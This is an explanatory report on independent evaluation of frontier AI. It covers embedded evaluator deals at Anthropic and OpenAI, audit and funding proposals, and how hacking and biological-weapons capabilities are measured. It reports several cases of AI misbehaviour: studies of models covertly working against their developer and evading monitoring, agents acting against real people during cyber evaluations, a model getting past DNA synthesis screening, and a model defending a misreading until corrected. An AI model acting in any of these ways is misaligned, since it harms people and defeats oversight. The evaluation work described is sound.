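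In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. On 18 September more than 100 signatories endorsed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, such evaluators would keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the company. The second condition is demanding. SecureBio, for example, licenses its tests to several frontier developers, and it would matter a good deal to an organisation of its size whether that counts as "significant".

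Negotiations over the details of these promises led to disagreement. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

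Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that six METR staff had begun work with employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The METR staff have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, but with less access and narrower rights to publish.

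OpenAI followed in November with four narrower agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They mostly concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Evaluator | Team or timetable | What it examines | What the developer can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and training | Confidential information |
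| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Confidential information, and what staff say if OpenAI will not formally confirm it and Apollo cannot establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments intended | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Confidential information |
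| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Specialists in model internals | Training runs, to help OpenAI monitor and debug them | Confidential information |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can veto a whole report. Anthropic can require METR to remove material. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but it may not redact Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for an embarrassing finding that nobody can exploit.

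Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will examine at least one internal-only model but can report publicly only on released ones. Of the pilot's restrictions, this comes closest to a veto. OpenAI must also approve individual staff members, and it decides on every request for further access. In return, Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee can also hear disputes. The public will therefore see all the findings only if the committee or OpenAI chooses to act on them publicly.

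Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

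The right to announce a redaction is valuable but limited. It lets readers know how much they are taking on trust and makes heavy redaction embarrassing for the developer, but heavy redaction evidently still happens. Redaction was less of a problem in the four-company exercise earlier in the year. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

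OpenAI's programme has drawn criticism for falling short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has retreated from the pledge, and says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That comparison seems fair, since Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to inspection, though it may still be useful.

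Anthropic's arrangement gives more access, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

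METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence that its ties to the company have not kept it from disagreeing publicly. The objection that outside evaluators lack authority is stronger. The law gives bank examiners access that a bank cannot revoke, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have access only as long as Anthropic allows it.

Embedded work is also hard for anyone else to repeat. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). None of the four OpenAI agreements covers whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The public still relies mostly on government institutes and specialists such as SecureBio to assess those risks, and they usually test a model from outside in the weeks before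 release.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Developers generally see outside evaluators as an addition to their own testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body, describes three uses for them: to confirm a developer's results, to add independent methods, and to supply expertise that the developer lacks. All three apply "where appropriate", and the developer judges when that is. One objection is that a company will be least likely to judge outside testing appropriate when it expects bad results. Outsiders often need a developer's help to get good performance out of a model. That is a reason for evaluators to talk to developers, but it does not show that developers should decide when an evaluation takes place.

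Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims using non-public information, and would examine the whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI.
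- AAL-2 involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. They propose it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

Even a good audit today would therefore not rule out that the developer had deliberately misled the auditor. Readers can at least learn this from a grade, but not from a phrase like "independently tested".

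Audits can also become a formality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people, presumably because a certificate is useful in court and in advertising even if the audit was poor. Brundage and colleagues share some of this worry and propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees company auditors. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to carry out the audits. This possible conflict of interest is another reason to want a strict overseer, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

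If the audited company picks and pays its auditor, it can shop around for a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky securities also paid for their ratings. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts to prevent such shopping and call for urgent work on other ways to pay. One option is pooled funding, in which developers, governments or philanthropists pay into a common fund and someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators.

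A pool breaks the link between a particular fee and a particular result, but it doesn't guarantee access, so a developer could still refuse whoever the clearinghouse sent. The pool's donors may also have their own interests, which is Bak-Coleman's complaint about the present system. Supporters could reply that a developer would have to turn away an accredited evaluator openly, and that a fund with many contributors is harder for any one of them to influence. Both replies seem right, but only a legal duty to admit the evaluator would fully solve the access problem.

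The Federation has also proposed using federally funded research and development centres, the contractor-run institutions that include most of the US national laboratories. These centres already have much of what an outside evaluator needs. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires them to be free of organisational conflicts of interest and gives them more access to sensitive government and supplier data than ordinary contractors get. Many also have staff with security clearances, which private evaluators mostly lack.

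However, that special access covers the government's suppliers and would not by itself open an AI company's unreleased models to inspection. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write auditing requirements into their contracts, which would partly solve this by binding any developer that wanted to sell to the state. The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, because they depend on the agency that sponsors them. Long contracts and an outside operator should make them less vulnerable to sudden political changes than CAISI, whose name has changed twice since the start of 2025. These arrangements would do less to get results published, because the sponsor could classify any finding it wanted kept secret.

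## How are hacking capabilities measured?

Evaluators test hacking ability with puzzles, known flaws in real software, and attacks on whole simulated networks. They can use hundreds of puzzles, which makes the scores fairly precise, but a model that solves them may still be unable to break into a company. A simulated network is much more realistic, but attacking one takes so long that evaluators often give each model only about ten attempts.

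### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a program or system with a deliberate weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to read the flag. Grading is easy because the evaluator only has to check whether the text the model submits matches the flag.

CTF-Archive, a public benchmark that CAISI developed, has 285 difficult challenges from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. A model's score is the percentage of challenges it solves. With 285 challenges, a score near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is low for this field.

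The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a suite of 96 narrow tasks, which it sorts by the experience a person would need. It uses 70 of them to compare models over time, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Of these, 18 are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks, UK AISI found.

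The experience levels make the results easy to picture, but they can mislead. A model that solves an expert-level puzzle has one of an expert's skills, but a real attack needs many in sequence. The puzzles are also designed to have a solution, whereas a real attacker can spend weeks on a system without knowing whether there is a way in.

### Exploit development

An exploit uses a software flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether models can write exploits for 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable program, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. The model has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can.

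The model doesn't have to find the flaw. The task is still realistic, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't updated.

Several earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a success. Crashing a program is much easier than taking it over, so Lee and Brumley award 16 separate flags for progress through five stages:

- reaching the faulty code
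- triggering the fault, for example by causing a crash
- gaining limited control inside the sandbox, a barrier that should contain any damage
- extending that control beyond the sandbox
- taking over the program and running code of the attacker's choice, known as arbitrary code execution.

Software grades the model's attempts using random secrets that change each time, so the model can't pass by claiming success or repeating an answer that worked before.

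The gap between models depends heavily on which stage is measured. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 27, but Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none in the main test. GPT-5.5 achieved it once when it ran in OpenAI's own coding software. The other seven models, all publicly available, never did. A flaw counts toward the 18 if any of three attempts succeeded, which is reasonable for measuring danger because an attacker can usually try again.

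Small changes to the set-up can also change scores. When Lee and Brumley's software reminded models to keep going or submit their work, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8 and had more technical failures that ended attempts early. CAISI runs its own version of ExploitBench with reminders on and reports the percentage of all flags captured, so its scores are not directly comparable with Lee and Brumley's.

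CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used CTF-Archive and ExploitBench to test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table gives percentages with standard errors.

| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |

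GLM-5.2 came last on both. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June 2026, and that it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have the top two scores on both benchmarks. GPT-5.5 leads by 4.9 points on CTF-Archive, but that is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so the two models could easily be equally good at puzzles. Mythos Preview leads by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, which is far too much to be noise from repeated runs. However, the small standard errors for ExploitBench probably don't include the uncertainty from the choice of flaws. All 41 are in one browser engine, and a different set could give noticeably different scores.

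ExploitBench has already lost much of its value for testing the best models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it in September 2026, but only 39% on a version OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, the perfect score doesn't mean the model can exploit every browser flaw.

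### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. UK AISI built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, a goal and a budget of 100 million tokens. Evaluators record how many steps it completes on average and how often it completes all 32.

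UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the range in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest US models had reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most reliable US models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

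The two institutes also ran ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, perhaps because of different settings or variation between runs. Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

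The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier but could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Both conclusions seem right. A single complete attack is enough to prove the second, but how often the model would succeed is much less certain.

### What ten attempts can and cannot show

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of completing the range on each attempt. After one success in ten, a 95% confidence interval gives the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with the result. The lower end is the value at which one or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance:

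1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.3%

The upper end is the value at which one success or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 45%

One success in ten therefore fits a model that almost never finishes and one that finishes nearly half the time. The same method gives these intervals for other results on The Last Ones:

| Completions | Model | 95% interval for the true rate |
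|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Kimi K3 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 in 10 | GPT-5.5; Mythos Preview when first tested | 7% to 65% |
| 6 in 10 | One of the two most reliable US models, July 2026 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 in 10 | The other | 35% to 93% |

Ten attempts per model can distinguish models whose success rates are far apart. If two models were equally capable, a split at least as uneven as one success against seven would occur only about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts. The difference is therefore statistically significant, even though the confidence intervals for the two results overlap. For one success against six, the figure is about 6%, which suggests a difference but misses the usual 5% threshold.

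The results don't show which of the two best models is more capable. An evaluator would need around 350 attempts with each model to have a good chance of telling a true success rate of 60% from one of 70%. UK AISI put the cost of a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 350 runs would cost roughly $30,000 per model. A government could afford that but would have little reason to pay it, since the difference hardly matters to anyone defending a network.

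The average number of steps completed captures more information from the same attempts, because a run that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. It places Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the US models more clearly than the number of completed attacks does. But it can misrepresent a typical run. Kimi K3's one complete attack raised its average, and its other nine attempts must have stopped at about step 15 on average. The steps also differ in difficulty, and a model that gets stuck on step 12 isn't tested on step 13. UK AISI adds that a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan, and the step count can't distinguish the two.

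The most serious limitation is that all ten attempts take place on the same network, and adding more would not fix this. The attempts show how reliably a model can attack The Last Ones, but it might do much better or worse on a different network. For this reason, UK AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than results from its narrow tasks.

The difference on ExploitBench, 0 in 41 against 20 in 41, is much firmer. The confidence interval for the first result extends up to about 9%, while the interval for the second runs from about 33% to 65%. Kimi K3 might occasionally have achieved arbitrary code execution on a larger set of similar flaws, but it was clearly far less capable than the strongest models.

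### How long a task can a model complete?

UK AISI also summarises a model's results on its narrow tasks as a single figure, the length of task the model can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a person. It borrowed the method from METR. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by UK AISI in May 2026, explains that the institute timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates how a model's success rate changes with task length and finds the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

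The 16-minute figure doesn't mean that the model works for 16 minutes, or that it can do everything an expert can do in that time. Models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. That means growing by a factor of about 5.9 a year.

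The faster figure doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each one in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. In May, UK AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend.

The institute's tasks were already too easy to measure the full ability of the newest models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth when the institute removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. That limit is deliberately low and keeps results comparable over the years, but scores under it understate what the newest models can do. Without it, these models succeed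 so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can complete.

The trend is good evidence that hacking ability was growing very quickly up to early 2026, but poor evidence of any later model's exact ability, because a model that passes every long task could have a limit of 15 hours or 150. Adding a few more tasks of the same length would not help much.

### Was Mythos Preview a real jump?

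Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 seemed about as good.

UK AISI's first test supported Anthropic's claims. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a second range that includes industrial control systems. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

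The institute later received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally good models would differ by that much in roughly a third of such comparisons. The first completions of Cooling Tower make an improvement more likely.

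The two versions also explain much of the dispute, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Some of the comparisons used the earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and many used benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum score. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found that the later version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval of three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The jump in exploitation therefore looks real, although its size is uncertain.

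Epoch AI found the evidence on models' ability to find software flaws much less clear, partly because every benchmark for it had become too easy. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to organisations searching their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on using them.

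Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already good at finding flaws. But the result is equally compatible with a large improvement, because heavily checked code may have almost no flaws left to find. A fairer test would give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same unexamined code. Epoch AI also thinks Mythos Preview was better at judging which flaws were serious and produced fewer false alarms, which would save defenders a lot of work.

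### Tests on real software

Irregular, a security firm, has since run a fairly similar test on a newer pair of models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests. The Atomic Challenges are 22 short tasks. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Irregular has not planted any flaws in these products, so the model may have to discover a new one.

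GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the FrontierCyber challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. It found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system. This comparison is better evidence of progress in finding flaws than a count of public reports, because both models faced the same challenges.

Irregular groups the challenges by expected difficulty, but its predictions are not very reliable. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. Neither model solved any in the top group, "Elite". Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets.

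GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had reported 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, and Irregular told Epoch AI that scores from different developers could be compared. On the evasion part of the Atomic Challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion presumably means avoiding detection, which would make it the most important skill when someone is defending the network.

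UK AISI has also tested models on its own cloud computing system. One model found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. UK AISI reported that finding the chain cost less than £150, and its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is a single case, but it shows that a model can apply the skills tested on ranges to a real system that wasn't designed as an exercise.

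### Do the tests include defenders?

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A real intruder who set off as many alarms might lose access within minutes. The range's designers also built in a route to full takeover. Success therefore shows that a model can take over a poorly protected network that nobody is monitoring. Many real networks are like that, but the most important ones should be better protected and monitored.

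By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. UK AISI built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. The model is told only to gain administrative control of the research network.

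GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attack attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate, so a small sample is convincing when the result is this one-sided. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

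Zero Energy adds some defences, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main gaps. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to an intrusion. UK AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. The designers had also intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected internal services, but a mistake in the network's configuration let them skip that step.

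That mistake makes the result weaker evidence that AI can beat a hardened network, although real networks have such mistakes too. It also helps reconcile the result with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not beat fully hardened targets, since an attacker needs only one weak point to get into a network with otherwise good security.

UK AISI has already used the harder ranges to compare other models. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June, which is consistent with UK AISI's earlier estimate of the lag.

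None of these published range results shows how a model performs against a defender who detects and responds to the attack. UK AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Such tests would need to record how soon the defender detects the model as well as whether the attack succeeds, because a slow, quiet attack and a fast, noisy one could reach the same goal but pose different problems. More realistic tests are also riskier to run. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after agents with internet access acted against real people, and resumed most of them around the start of October with tighter controls.

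### Do models make people better hackers?

All the tests above measure a model working alone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift directly in a trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers gave 157 people with varying technical skill a series of hacking challenges and let only half of them use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

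Access to AI made little clear difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest of three attacks, it raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' rate by five, but the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Only a very large uplift would have been detectable on those attacks, so not finding one is weak evidence that the models were useless. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack, which suggests that AI helped them more with starting an attack than with finishing it.

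The models refused some requests from half of the people with AI, so the trial tested models with their safeguards working, unlike most of the range tests. All the models were also older than Mythos Preview. The trial probably understates the uplift available from the newest models, because a novice with GPT-5 still had to do much of the attack, while a novice with GPT-6 Astra without safeguards might only have to start it and wait.

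## How are biological and chemical weapons risks measured?

Evaluators can't safely let someone try to build a weapon with a model's help, so they use safer substitutes. The cheapest is a written exam for the model. Other methods come progressively closer to what an attacker would have to do, and generally cost more: troubleshooting questions, tasks with biological software, studies in which people write laboratory plans, and finally trials in real laboratories. The results become less alarming as the tests get closer to a real attack. The best models now outscore every human expert on a leading virology exam, but the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether novices finished the work.

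### Knowledge questions

The UK AI Security Institute has two private exams, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By late 2025 the best models scored about 1.6 times as high as those experts, or roughly 61%.

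SecureBio's hardest exam, World Class Bio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Models answer in their own words, and graders check for points that an answer must or must not contain. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% in April 2026 and beat every expert except one who had answered only two questions. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 68%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts the improvement over GPT-5.5 at about nine percentage points, although the two published scores are almost 15 points apart. The later comparison may have used the released version of GPT-5.5 or different supporting software.

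Many biology benchmark questions are now too easy to distinguish between models, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026). The study used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult questions that are supposed to be relevant to real-world risk. A small rise in a model's average score could therefore conceal a large rise on those questions.

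A low score on a test of laboratory knowledge is more informative than a high one. A model that doesn't know how laboratory work is done can't teach it, so developers could once cite low scores as evidence of low risk. They can't make that argument when a model scores high, but a high score doesn't show that anyone could use the knowledge.

### Laboratory troubleshooting

Experiments often fail for reasons that textbooks don't cover but experienced scientists learn to recognise. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures this practical knowledge with 322 questions, many with images. It focuses on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leaves out openly hazardous material.

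The scores look low because a model must select all the correct statements in a list and none of the wrong ones to get a question right. With five statements, a random guess would be right about one time in 32. Human experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test. These two scores are not directly comparable because they cover different questions. The Beam report also puts the full test at 279 questions, so it may describe a different version of the test.

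Ranking models against individual experts is fairer. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5 did better than all of them. Later models can't rank any higher, even though GPT-5.5 still got almost half the questions wrong.

VCT questions use expert vocabulary, but a novice may not know how to describe a problem that precisely. UK AISI tried to correct for this with questions written as if by a novice who has taken a photograph and wants to know what went wrong. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and models first beat them in mid-2025. This is better evidence that models could help beginners, but it doesn't show that a beginner would notice the problem, photograph the right thing and carry out the advice.

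### Tasks with biological software

An AI agent can do some biological work itself, because much of modern biology is done on computers. SecureBio has three sets of agent tasks. The tasks in ABC-Bench include writing code for a laboratory robot and getting past DNA synthesis screening. ABLE has nine tasks in designing a protein with specialised AI tools. In ReproBAIT, the agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it.

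GPT-5.5 beat the median human expert on ABC-Bench, though earlier models had done as well or better. It refused so much of ABLE that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. On ReproBAIT, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' performance. A version without safeguards found a known way past one commercial screening program in most attempts, but SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

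RAND has tested an earlier stage, in which an agent has to choose a biological tool and start using it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could manage these first interactions, which might reduce the expertise a person needs. The study had seven agents choose between tools but examined only two tools closely. It recommends separate tests of whether agents can produce good designs.

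RAND's *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026) warns that the meaning of such results depends on design choices that evaluators often leave unstated. One such choice is how to score refusals. Counting each refusal as zero makes a cautious model look incapable, but excluding refusals may leave a score based on an unusually easy part of the test. SecureBio reports ABC-Bench results both ways, though this doesn't fully solve the problem because GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the answer.

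A design that passes on a computer may still fail in a laboratory. ABLE uses other AI tools to score some proteins, so a high score means those tools predict the protein will work. Biology agents could become much more worrying if they also controlled laboratory experiments. The Frontier Model Forum notes that agents may increasingly coordinate several tools across a whole project, including automated laboratory work.

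None of these tests measures how much a model would help a skilled scientist. SecureBio assesses this by having its own biologists talk to the model. Three of them spent about 22 hours with GPT-5.5. Given a research aim and a set of samples, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real study that had not yet been published. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until an expert pointed it out. SecureBio later judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift, though the experts still had to supply their own judgement. These are informed opinions, but neither evaluation had a comparison group of experts working without the model.

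### Can novices write a workable protocol?

UK AISI found that frontier models gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (a set of laboratory instructions). The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result is easy to misread. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as probability. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If 20% of the internet group succeed, their odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which converts back into a probability of

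1.175 / (1 + 1.175) ≈ 54%

That is 2.7 times the original probability. The gain depends heavily on how well people do without AI:

| Success with the internet alone | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Range for 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

UK AISI doesn't say in its summary of the result which row is closest to the truth. All three rows would be substantial improvements, but an attacker would still usually fail to write a feasible protocol in the top row's scenario.

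A novice might be unable to follow a protocol that the human study counted as "feasible". When UK AISI tests models alone, AI graders score each protocol out of ten, and any protocol scoring below five lacks at least one essential part. The institute has confirmed some of these scores by trying selected protocols in a laboratory. If UK AISI graded the human study the same way, "feasible" means that no essential part is missing.

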